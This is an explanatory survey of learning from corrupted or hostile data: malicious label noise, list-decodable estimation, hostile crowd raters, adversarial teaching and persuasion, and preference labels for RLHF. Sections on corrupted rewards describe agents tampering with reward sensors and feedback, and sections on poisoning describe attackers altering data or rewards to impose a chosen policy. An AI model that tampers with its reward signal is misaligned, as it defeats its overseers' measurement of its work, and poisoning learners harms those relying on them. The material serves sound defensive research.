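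Suppose a mail filter learns from 1,000 messages that honest users have marked "wanted" or "spam", plus 100 that an attacker has marked. One in ten of the honest messages is a certain newsletter. If people want the newsletter, the honest examples include 100 copies marked "wanted", and the attacker adds 100 marked "spam". If the newsletter is spam, the honest copies are marked "spam" and the attacker's are marked "wanted". Either way, the filter receives 100 copies with each mark and the same 900 other messages, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. Whichever mark it chooses for the newsletter, in one of the two cases it will misclassify every copy, which is 10% of the mail.

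The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 examples, or 9.1%. In general, if the disputed cases make up a share $e$ of the honest data, the attacker has to match them:

$$\eta = (1-\eta)\,e \quad\Rightarrow\quad \eta = \frac{e}{1+e}$$

An attacker with a larger share can make the surplus examples honest. To guarantee an error below $e$, the corrupted share must therefore stay below $e/(1+e)$, which is about 9% for an error of 10% and 1% for an error of 1%. Kearns and Li's proof has separate supplies of positive and negative examples but works the same way.

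Random label noise does far less damage than an attacker's false labels at the same rate, because the attacker puts all of its errors where they can cancel out correct labels. A clerk who flips labels at random spreads the errors over every kind of message, so most labels for each kind stay correct at any error rate below one half.

The bound is close to what learners can achieve. Kearns and Li show that a rule which disagrees with almost as few examples as possible has an error below $e$ if $\eta$ is under $e/4$ and there are enough examples. They also state that their results hold for randomised rules, but the bound doesn't. For example, a filter that delivers the newsletter half the time is wrong on 5% of the mail in both worlds. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that, in general, the best error a learner can guarantee is $\eta/(1-\eta)$ if it gives a fixed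 answer in each case, and half that if it may randomise. A learner that randomises can therefore keep its error to about 10% with up to a sixth of its data corrupted. But it still doesn't know whether the newsletter is spam, and reporting a probability of 50% would be more useful than tossing a coin.

Attackers do more harm if they can see all the data first and choose which examples to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two cases. When the attacker chooses, the best error for fixed answers is $2\eta$. If 20% of the mail were copies of the newsletter, an attacker could reverse the marks on half of them by changing only 10% of the examples. The newsletter's marks would then be evenly split, and the filter could be wrong on all 20%.

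Blanc brings this down to $1.5\eta$ with randomised answers. It falls further, to $\eta$, if the learner also has a trustworthy sample of unmarked messages. The sample shows how common each kind of message really is, although it doesn't directly show which messages are spam. In the first newsletter example, it would show that someone had doubled the number of newsletters, so the learner would know where the attack was, but not which of the two marks was false.

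### When most of the data is false

If more than half of the data may be false, a learner can't go with the majority. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that the learner can often still narrow the answer down to a few possibilities.

Suppose 1,000 sensors report the temperature of the same tank, and an attacker controls 750 of them. The 250 honest sensors give readings within a degree or so of 20°C. The attacker can make three more clusters of 250, at 35, 50 and 65°C, and a learner can't tell from the readings alone which cluster is true. Those three clusters use all 750 of the attacker's sensors, so it can't make a fourth of that size. If it instead puts its readings close to the honest ones, it shifts the estimate only slightly, and if it scatters them, they don't form a cluster. The learner can therefore report four candidates and be sure that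 one is about right. If an engineer then dips a thermometer into the tank and reads 20.6°C, the learner can pick the 20°C cluster.

Charikar and colleagues define two kinds of success that correspond to the list and the thermometer:

- A problem is *list-decodable*, with list size $m$ and error $\epsilon$, if an efficient algorithm can output at most $m$ answers of which at least one is within $\epsilon$ of the truth.
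- In *semi-verified learning*, the learner has $n$ data points, of which an unknown share $\alpha$ come from the real source and the rest could be anything. It also has $k$ verified points that certainly come from the real source.

A method for learning from a few verified points can be converted into a method for producing a list of candidate answers that includes a good one, and vice versa. About $\log m$ verified points are enough to choose among $m$ candidates. A learner with no verified points can guess which points are real. If a method needs three verified points and a quarter of the data is real, about one random triple in 64 is entirely real, so running the method on a few hundred random triples will almost certainly produce at least one good answer among many bad ones.

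A dataset with some verified points is an extreme case of data that varies in reliability, the subject of *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025). Estimation is generally impossible if every point has at least a 50% chance of being corrupt, but a few clean points can make a large, heavily corrupted dataset usable.

The candidates in the list may not be very accurate. In the tank, the clusters were far apart and there was only one number to estimate. But when there are many numbers to estimate, an attacker can surround the real cluster with fakes that pull the estimate a little in many directions. If the real data have a spread of $\sigma$ in each direction, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of at most roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is ten times the spread when 1% of the data are real.

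Later methods improved on this for data that follow a bell curve, but their error still grew as $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$. Their lists could be short because each candidate must account for at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. If the candidates are far enough apart that at least half of each one's points lie in a region of its own, $l$ candidates together account for at least $\alpha l/2$ of the data. This share can't exceed 1, so there are at most $2/\alpha$ candidates.

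In November 2025, Chen, Compton and colleagues, in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can contain an answer as accurate as the learner likes. To get within $\epsilon$ standard deviations of the truth, the list needs about

$$L = \exp\left(\frac{c\,\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

candidates, where $c$ is a constant. This doesn't depend on how many numbers the learner is estimating, and they prove that no method can do with a list of a smaller order. The list grows very quickly with accuracy. If $c$ were 1 and a quarter of the data were real, an error of 0.5 would take about 2,200 candidates, and an error of 0.1 would take more than $10^{83}$.

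The number of verified points grows much more slowly, as $\log L/\epsilon^2$. With the same assumptions and an error of 0.1, that is about 19,000 points. Averaging verified points alone would take about 100 for each number to be estimated, so the untrusted data would save verified points only if there were more than about 190 numbers, and would save a great many if there were 10,000. The algorithm shows how much information mostly false data can contain, but it is impractical even for an error of 0.5 because the amount of untrusted data it needs is exponential in $L$.

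### A few judgments of one's own

The same idea makes ratings from a partly hostile crowd usable. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who wants to pick the best items from a large collection that workers have rated. Only a share $\alpha$ of the workers, which can be well under half, are reliable. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

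Without any ratings of the manager's own, the task is impossible. A hostile group could copy the reliable workers' habits perfectly but shuffle the items, so that it praised a random selection as consistently as the reliable workers praised the good ones. With some ratings of their own, the manager can succeed as follows:

1. Each worker rates a small random selection of items. Two workers will rarely have rated the same ones, so the manager can't compare them directly.
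2. An algorithm fills in the missing ratings, under a constraint that favours a small number of distinct types of rater. Reliable workers broadly agree, so their completed lists look alike.
3. After the workers have finished, the manager rates some random items and scores each worker's completed list against these ratings.
4. The manager averages the best-scoring lists, up to a share $\alpha$ of the workers, and takes the items that come out on top.

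There can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups as large as the reliable one, so the manager's ratings have few groups to choose between. If the manager wants the best share $\beta$ of the items and accepts an average quality up to $\epsilon$ below the best possible, the ratings needed are, leaving out constant factors,

$$\text{manager: } \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{each worker: } \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}$$

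With 40% of workers reliable, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, that comes to about 160 ratings by the manager and 20,000 by each worker. Neither figure grows with the size of the collection, as long as the number of workers grows with it. The manager's figure is close to the minimum possible. Few workers would rate 20,000 items, but Steinhardt and colleagues think the workers' figure is probably well above the minimum.

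The method assumes nothing about the hostile workers, but it requires the reliable ones to make independent errors. When the manager thinks one item is clearly better than another, the reliable workers' average ratings must also broadly agree with the manager, though some workers can be harsher than others. A worker whose yes-or-no ratings match the manager's only 60% of the time still counts as reliable, but the guarantee is weaker.

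A learner can use even fewer checks if it chooses them well. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) shows how to do this when 80% of the crowd may be hostile. In a simplified version, 20 of 100 workers are honest and never make mistakes, and the other 80 are liars. If more than 80 workers agree on an answer, at least one of them is honest, so the answer is right. If 80 or fewer agree, the learner looks up the true answer and dismisses everyone who got it wrong, which removes at least 20 liars. The liars can therefore force at most four checks before they are all dismissed, as long as the learner lowers its threshold to match the smaller crowd.

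Zeng and Shen's algorithm asks only a few workers about each item and lets honest workers make some errors, at a rate below a sixteenth of the share of workers who are honest. The number of checks still doesn't grow with the size of the task. A crowd can also be mostly wrong without any hostility. Zeng and Shen give the example of a survey in which more than 60% of people thought that the capital of Pennsylvania was Philadelphia (it is Harrisburg).

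Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, ask how small the share of honest workers can be. Suppose each worker labels two items as good or bad, and honest workers never err. If exactly a quarter of the workers are honest, the rest can arrange their answers so that all four combinations of labels are equally common for every pair of items, and the data contain no information. If slightly more than a quarter are honest, the true combination appears more than a quarter of the time, so some other combination appears less than a quarter of the time and the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every pair leaves so few possible labelings of the whole set that a fixed number of verified answers is enough to label nearly all the items correctly.

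With ten items per worker, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,024. But the number of workers has to be roughly the number of items raised to the tenth power, or $10^{20}$ workers for a hundred items.

### Agents that act on corrupted rewards

An agent that acts also chooses which data it will see, and a false reward can attract it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), they define a *corrupt-reward decision process*. It has the usual states, actions and rules for moving between states. Each state $s$ also has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

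$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In the shower, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In an uncorrupted state, it returns the true reward. The agent sees only the returned reward $\hat R$, but its success depends on the true reward $\dot R$. Its *regret* is how far its true total reward falls short of the best possible total.

If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, no agent can do well. To prove it, take any world and build its mirror image, with true rewards $\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s)$ and corruption $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The observed rewards are the same in both:

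$$C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds. If its true rewards over $t$ steps add up to $G$ in the first world, they add up to $t-G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any agent could get in the first world. The highest total in the mirror world is then $t-m$, and the agent's regrets are

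$$M - G \qquad\text{and}\qquad (t-m)-(t-G) = G - m$$

These two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more. The worst possible agent has regret $M-m$, so every agent has at least half that regret in some world. A robot that suspects the shower's reward is corrupt and bakes cakes instead faces the same problem, because the reward for baking might be the corrupt one.

An agent can do badly even when few states have corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can reach any state. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence, and uses Bayes' theorem to infer the true ones, can still have nearly the largest possible regret. After visiting every state, it settles in the one that seems best, but the same observations are possible in a world where that state is the worst. The agent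 can't tell which world it is in because it can observe each state's reward only from that state.

*Decoupled feedback* removes this restriction by letting the agent learn about states it isn't in. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and knows that at most one of the rooms corrupts its observations. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, or both could be 0 (if the shower is corrupt), or both could be 1 (if the kitchen is). Now suppose it can also check each room's reward while standing in the other, and it again gets 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. Any other pair of true rewards would require both rooms to be corrupt, so the observed rewards must be correct.

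In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if at most $q$ states are corrupt and it can observe that reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the observations are wrong, so the majority is right. A safe state might be the laboratory, where engineers have checked the sensors and a person can carefully evaluate what the robot did elsewhere. The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it observes. This assumption fits a faulty sensor but not a person who is mistaken about showers, because that person will be wrong wherever the agent is.

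Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea into a practical training method. At each step, the agent takes one action, asks a supervisor about another drawn separately from the same policy, and learns only from the answer. Suppose a robot can work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score comes back. An ordinary learner gets 10 for pressing and 1 for working, so it learns to press. With decoupled questions, a robot that has just pressed the button receives 11 if it asks about working and 10 if it asks about pressing. If it has just worked, it receives 1 for a question about working and 0 for one about pressing. Working scores one point higher in both cases, so the robot learns to work.

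In simulated three-dimensional environments, standard agents learned to tamper with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did their tasks well. The guarantee holds only if tampering changes the score by the same amount for every question. For example, it would fail if a button raised the score only for questions about pressing buttons.

An agent with no decoupled feedback can limit the damage by not aiming for the highest reward. Everitt and colleagues analyse a *quantilising* agent, which picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose 0.1% of states are corrupt, and high rewards are common enough that at least 3.2% of states have an observed reward above 0.968. Then at most about one in 32 of the states the agent picks from is corrupt, and its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. If high rewards are rare, most of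 the states above the threshold may be corrupt, and the agent loses this protection.

### What the worst case implies for practice

These limits assume an attacker who knows what honest data would look like in both worlds and can imitate it perfectly, which most real attackers can't do. A forger may reuse phrases, submit everything in one night or get details wrong, and a learner that notices can do much better than the limits suggest. But an attacker who learns what the defence looks for can stop leaving these clues. Without any trusted evidence, no filter can stop every attack.

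Kearns and Li's percentages do not guarantee accuracy on any particular subject. A developer who believes that only 0.1% of the training data is corrupt can expect high overall accuracy, but if the newsletter accounts for 100 honest messages in a million, an attacker needs only 100 false examples to create a tie. The filter could then get every newsletter wrong and still be right about 99.99% of the mail. The risk to a subject depends on the share of corrupt examples among those about that subject. Language models are particularly vulnerable because so many of the subjects in their training data are rare.

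A trusted check helps only if its result would differ between the possibilities the learner is trying to distinguish. Verifying a thousand messages from other senders would not help the learner judge the newsletter, but verifying one copy of it could settle the question. Reweighting raters by their past accuracy has the same limitation. Checking the points on which sources disagree, as Zeng and Shen do, is therefore better than checking at random. The attacker must also be unable to manipulate the check, which is why Steinhardt and colleagues have the manager rate items only after the workers have finished.

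When no check is available in time, the agent facing two camps of technicians can still look for an action that is acceptable whichever camp is right. If it has to send someone to repair one of the lines, it can treat both as pressurised and have the crew isolate them further upstream. This takes longer than acting on the true account, but the crew's safety doesn't depend on the agent guessing which camp to believe.

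## Adversarial teaching: examples chosen to mislead

The attacker who targeted the newsletter had to mark messages falsely. A source can also mislead a learner while keeping a perfect record of accuracy, by choosing which true statements to pass on.

Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, distinguish lying from misleading with a truth and from saying nothing useful. They asked 96 students to imagine themselves in situations where they might want to deceive someone. In one, a man who won $2,000 at poker in Las Vegas but lost $4,500 on other games comes home to a wife who asks whether he gambled. Across seven such situations, 37% of the answers were the full truth, 10% were lies, and 37% were misleading truths such as "I won $2000 playing Poker". That answer would mislead the wife if she assumed that he had told her everything that mattered.

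### Two examples in place of a thousand

The mathematics of choosing examples comes from research on helpful teachers. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines its subject as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target, where the target is what the teacher wants the learner to conclude. The smallest number of examples needed to teach the target is called the *teaching dimension*, which Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied in 1995.

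*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how many fewer examples a learner needs when a teacher chooses them and the target is a threshold. Suppose a seal starts to leak at some pressure between 0 and 10 bar, a learner wants to know that pressure to within 0.01 bar, and each test shows clearly whether the seal holds. If the tests are at random pressures, the learner needs about 1,000 of them, because $n$ random tests are about $10/n$ bar apart. If the learner picks the pressures, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs about ten tests. A teacher who knows that the seal starts to leak at 6.3 bar can show the learner two tests, one at 6.295 bar where it held and one at 6.305 bar where it leaked. Two tests are enough for any accuracy the learner wants.

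In general, if $A(D)$ is what the learner's algorithm concludes from a set of examples $D$, the teacher solves

$$\min_D \;\; \text{distance}\big(A(D),\,\theta^*\big) + \eta\,\text{cost}(D)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the target, the cost is often just the number of examples, and $\eta$ sets how much the teacher cares about keeping it low. The target doesn't have to be true. A hostile teacher solves the same problem with a false $\theta^*$, and if it is tampering with an existing dataset, the cost is the size of its changes, which it wants to keep small to avoid detection.

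Suppose a supplier wants the learner to believe that a seal is good up to 8 bar. The supplier shows two genuine tests, one at 6.2 bar where the seal held and one at 9.8 bar where it leaked. A learner that takes the midpoint concludes that the threshold is 8.0 bar. The supplier can add 50 more genuine results below 6.2 bar and 50 above 9.8 bar without moving the midpoint. A learner that assumes the tests were chosen at random will then believe its estimate is accurate to within about 0.1 bar, although it is off by 1.7 bar.

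This learner could have detected the trick, because 102 random tests would almost never leave a gap of 3.6 bar. It could also have reported the gap instead of the midpoint. True results can't rule out the true threshold, so it always lies between the highest pressure at which the seal held and the lowest at which it leaked.

A teacher has to know how the learner draws conclusions, and even a friendly teacher sometimes has to lie. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that estimates the slope of a line from a single point as $xy/(x^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ pulls the estimate towards zero. If the true slope is 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the learner concludes 0.5 from the correct point $x=1$, $y=1$. To get it to conclude 1, the teacher must report $y=2$. A learner with $\lambda=2$ would conclude 2/3 from the same report. Whether the teacher tells the truth therefore doesn't determine whether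 the learner ends up with a true belief. A hostile teacher also does worse if it misjudges the learner, although one that can't see the algorithm may still be able to try out datasets and watch the results.

### The best of a large pool

Each test of the seal was decisive, so it was noticeable when results were left out. Selection is harder to detect when the evidence is noisy. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, with 414 students playing in pairs. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. In red urns 45% of the balls had the letter A, and in yellow urns 10% did. The sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of them to the receiver but couldn't fake any. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers thought red was more likely.

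If a sender may show one ball and always shows the best available, an A is worth less the more balls there were to choose from:

| Balls drawn | Chance of at least one A, red urn | Chance of at least one A, yellow urn | Odds on red after seeing an A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 1.005 to 1 |

On seeing an A, receivers should then give red a probability of 0.82 when the sender had one ball and 0.50 when the sender had 50. Their average guesses were 0.82 and 0.64, so they allowed for the senders' selection, but not enough. A minority of senders declined to show good balls from a yellow urn, even though this reduced their own payoff, so the correct probability in the 50-ball game was slightly above 0.50. Even allowing for how senders behaved, guesses in that game were about 10 points too high on average. These receivers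 also knew exactly how many balls the sender had, whereas someone reading a company's one favourable trial seldom knows how many trials it ran.

Forcing senders to disclose would hardly have helped, because they nearly always showed as many balls as the rules allowed when they had 10 or 50 to choose from.

### A judge who makes no mistakes

Farina and colleagues' receivers reasoned imperfectly, but a source can also influence receivers who reason perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove this in *Bayesian Persuasion* for a source that can't hide results. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. Both the prosecutor and the judge know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must report the outcome in full. The judge knows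 how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge correctly works out that each of these 60 is guilty with probability one half and convicts them all, while the other 40 are certainly innocent.

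Bayes' theorem requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the starting probability:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$$

Many sets of beliefs have that average, and the prosecutor picks the one that produces the most convictions. Correct updating protects the judge from becoming less accurate. The judge would be right 70 times in 100 by acquitting everyone, and is also right 70 times with the prosecutor's investigation, which leads to 30 correct convictions, 30 wrong ones and 40 correct acquittals. The investigation therefore gains the prosecutor 60 convictions without making the judge more accurate.

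The judge would do better by committing to a higher standard, such as convicting only at 90% certainty. The prosecutor's best investigation would then point to guilt for the 30 guilty defendants and only about 3 innocent ones, and the judge would be right nearly 97% of the time. The commitment is hard to keep, because conviction would still seem the better choice when a defendant is 60% likely to be guilty. It also backfires if no available test can reach 90%, since every guilty defendant then goes free.

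The prosecutor needs to know the judge's starting belief. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If this prosecutor assumes that 40% of defendants are guilty and designs the investigation accordingly, it will point to guilt for two in three innocent defendants. A judge who knows that the rate is 30% will then put the probability of guilt at only 0.39 when the investigation points to guilt, and will acquit everyone.

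### Teaching through rewards

A hostile teacher can also reach an agent that learns by trial and error, by altering the rewards it receives or the way its surroundings respond. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, state the problem formally. Let $M$ be the real environment, $\hat M$ the altered one, and $\rho(\pi, \hat M)$ the long-run score of a way of behaving, or *policy*, $\pi$. The attacker wants the agent to adopt a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and looks for the smallest sufficient change:

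$$\min_{\hat M}\; \text{cost}(\hat M, M) \quad \text{so that} \quad \rho(\pi^\dagger, \hat M) \ge \rho(\pi, \hat M) + \epsilon \;\text{ for every other } \pi$$

An agent that learns well will then learn the target policy $\pi^\dagger$. Rakhsha and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on how much the attacker must change the environment, which depend mainly on how much worse the target is than its alternatives in the real environment. Altering rewards works under mild conditions, but altering only the transition dynamics is sometimes not enough.

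Such an attack can change only a small share of the agent's rewards. Suppose an inspection robot earns 5 for checking a pump and 3 for staying at its dock, and an attacker who wants it to stay reports 2 for every check. If the robot checks the pump 100 times in its first 10,000 steps before it learns to stay at the dock, the attacker has falsified 1% of those rewards. The other 99% are accurate, but the robot can't treat even those as its own experience when judging this attacker, because the attacker could have changed them too, just as the technician could recalibrate the flow sensor.

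Some environments make it hard for an attacker to mislead a learner by tampering with rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers environments in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of features. It gives an exact test of whether an attacker can impose a given policy with an amount of tampering that becomes negligible per step. Otherwise, the total tampering needed grows in proportion to the length of training, even if the learner has no special defences. For example, if a learner assumes that reward changes in a straight line as a valve opens, half open can never look better than both shut and fully open, so no one can teach it to prefer half open. The same assumption would also prevent it from learning that half open was best if that were true.

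### Defences and what they cost

A learner can try to model how its source picked the examples. Ransom and colleagues, building on work about helpful teachers such as Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, assume that a sender who knows the truth $h$ picks the hint $x$ with probability

$$P(x \mid h) \propto P_{\text{receiver}}(h \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

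Here $\alpha$ is positive for a sender who wants the receiver to find the truth, negative for one who wants to hide it, and zero for one who picks examples at random. The receiver infers $h$ and $\alpha$ together.

Suppose a treasure map is either A or B, with equal probability, and the sender can give one of two true hints. A trusting receiver would give A a probability of 0.8 after the first hint and 0.2 after the second. A friend ($\alpha = 1$) gives the first hint 80% of the time when the map is A and 20% of the time when it is B, so that hint favours A by 4 to 1. An enemy ($\alpha = -1$) reverses these percentages, so the same hint favours B by 4 to 1. If the sender is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, the probability of A stays at 0.5 after either hint.

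A learner's suspicion also changes what an opponent tells them. In an experiment with 76 adults, Ransom and colleagues had people protect a treasure map using only true hints. They gave misleading hints much more often when they knew the other player expected a hint from a teammate, and shifted towards uninformative hints when the other player expected one from an opponent. An earlier version of the experiment, which only implied how suspicious the other player was, found no such effect.

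If a learner can choose its own questions, the source no longer selects the examples. With the seal, the learner would need ten tests instead of the two a good teacher would need, and it might burst some seals. With the urn, the receiver could ask for the seventh ball drawn, and an A would again be 4.5-to-1 evidence even if the sender had 50 balls to choose from. If the learner puts its questions to the source itself, the source may lie, but a later check can at least expose a lie.

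A biased sender's choice of examples can still be more informative than a random one. Suppose the sender has ten balls and may show three. Ten balls from a red urn include at least three As 90% of the time, and ten from a yellow urn only 7% of the time, so whether the sender can show three As usually reveals the urn's colour. In Farina and colleagues' experiment, senders' choices carried more information when they had ten balls to choose from than when they had only three. Letting senders show more balls helped receivers a great deal when the pool was ten, but not measurably when it was 50.

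Sources with opposed interests can correct one another. The supplier who wants a high estimate for the seal will leave out the test that leaked at 6.4 bar, but a competitor who wants a low estimate will report it. The learner then knows that the threshold lies between 6.2 and 6.4 bar. Similarly, a defence lawyer who could order further tests could overturn most of the prosecutor's 60 convictions, because they rest on even odds of guilt. If a test confirmed the guilt of one of the 60, only 29 of the other 59 would be guilty, and the judge would acquit them all. The prosecutor would therefore need much stronger evidence from the start. Opposed sources help less in the urn example. With 50 balls to choose from, one side can nearly always show three As and the other three Ds, the most common letter in yellow urns, whichever urn the balls came from. The two sides must also have access to the same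 evidence and no reason to collude.

The last defence is to explore without the teacher, but children do this less after a demonstration. According to *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, Bonawitz and colleagues found that children who had seen a teacher demonstrate one function of a toy concentrated almost only on that function, while children who had seen no demonstration were more likely to discover the others. The children can reasonably infer that nothing else is worth finding if the teacher is helpful and knows the toy, since such a teacher would have shown them. The demonstration seems to matter more than the teacher's presence. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, found that signs of teaching did not restrict preschool children's exploration when nobody showed them how the toy worked. When an attacker controls an agent's rewards, exploring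 helps only if some of the results reach the agent by a route the attacker can't alter.

One objection to all these defences is that most teachers are not enemies, and a learner that is always suspicious of how examples were selected loses what good teachers offer. The loss can be large. Zhu and colleagues report that learners who know that their teacher is helpful, and know how the teacher chooses examples, can learn from fewer examples than learners who don't. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) describes a program that learns patterns in text from examples people chose to teach it, and finds that the way those examples cluster can greatly help learning. A learner that treated the examples as a random sample, or as an attempt to mislead it, would miss this benefit.

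The objection has less force where the examples are enough to settle the question. If the results are genuine, a seal that held at 6.295 bar and leaked at 6.305 has its threshold between the two, whoever picked the tests, and a suspicious learner loses nothing by accepting them. Suspicion holds a learner back when it has to infer something from the teacher's choice of examples, as when a child concludes from one demonstration that the toy does nothing else. A learner unsure of its teacher can accept what the examples prove and use its own few tests to check what they only suggest. With the supplier's results, that means testing the seal at 8 bar, where a single leak would show that the supplier's figure was too high.

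## Human feedback as evidence about what people want

Developers who train a language model on preference labels are trying to measure what people want, but most of their evidence comes from what people choose when asked. They can't test this directly, as a learner that doubts a supplier's figures for a seal can test the seal itself. To use people's choices, they need a theory of how a rater's choices relate to what the rater wants.

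### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a theory that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer $y$ has a hidden score $r(y)$, and a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Developers train the reward model to minimise the average of $-\ln \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$ over all the labels, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, A's score ends up about 1 higher than B's.

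The theory assumes that all raters share one scale of quality and that they make fewer mistakes as the gap in quality grows, but either assumption can be false.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. If 70% of choices in each comparison go this way, no set of scores can reproduce them, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score, as if people didn't care which one they got. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a more general model that can represent such cycles. But no answer in a cycle beats all the others, so the developer still has to decide what to train the language model towards. The problem also affects AI raters. Any model that gives each answer a single score implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as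 often as A beats B or B beats C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested language models' own choices for this pattern and found that they broke it in nearly all cases.

Raters may also judge answers by different standards. Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. If raters see each pair equally often, A wins 55% of its comparisons and B wins 72.5%, because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, even though most raters prefer A to B. This average win rate is a version of the Borda score from voting theory, which *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses for preference labels. B may well be the better answer to give, since nobody ranks it last. Still, it wins only because C was among the answers compared, and the labels don't record how strongly anyone prefers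 one answer to another.

Collecting more pairwise comparisons can't always reveal how raters' preferences differ. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each answer wins half its comparisons, as it would if raters were spread evenly over all six possible orders. But B is a compromise that nobody ranks last in the first case, while a third of raters rank it last in the second. If each comparison comes from a different person, the two cases produce the same data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to tell such groups apart.

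The assumption about mistakes fails when raters can't see what matters. If a program has a hidden security hole and 70% of raters prefer it to a safe one, the reward model scores it 0.85 points higher, however serious the hole is. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes some versions of the theory that multiply the gap in scores by a precision $\gamma_u$ for each rater $u$. With a gap of 1, a careful rater with $\gamma_u = 2$ chooses the better answer 88% of the time, and a careless one with $\gamma_u = 0.5$ does so 62% of the time. This corrects for carelessness but not for flaws that most raters miss.

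### How often raters agree

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. *WorldJen* (2026) found 66.9% agreement among seven people who compared AI-generated videos, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found about 80% on legal answers when annotators followed a written scoring guide. In a dataset that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined, two screened experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. They could also call a tie, which leaves more ways to disagree.

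Reported agreement is much higher for some other datasets, partly because of how their makers filter the data or measure agreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports substantial agreement after removing the 15% of samples on which annotators reached no consensus. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports agreement of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1, using a measure that penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

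The study of research reports treats its 71.4% agreement rate between experts as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on the labels, but the true limit can be higher. If each expert independently picks the more popular report about 83% of the time, two experts agree about 71% of the time. A model that always predicted the more popular report would still match about 83% of the labels.

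People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Bradley and Terry's theory predicts this pattern, since larger gaps between answers should produce more consistent choices. But with only 75 comparisons, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

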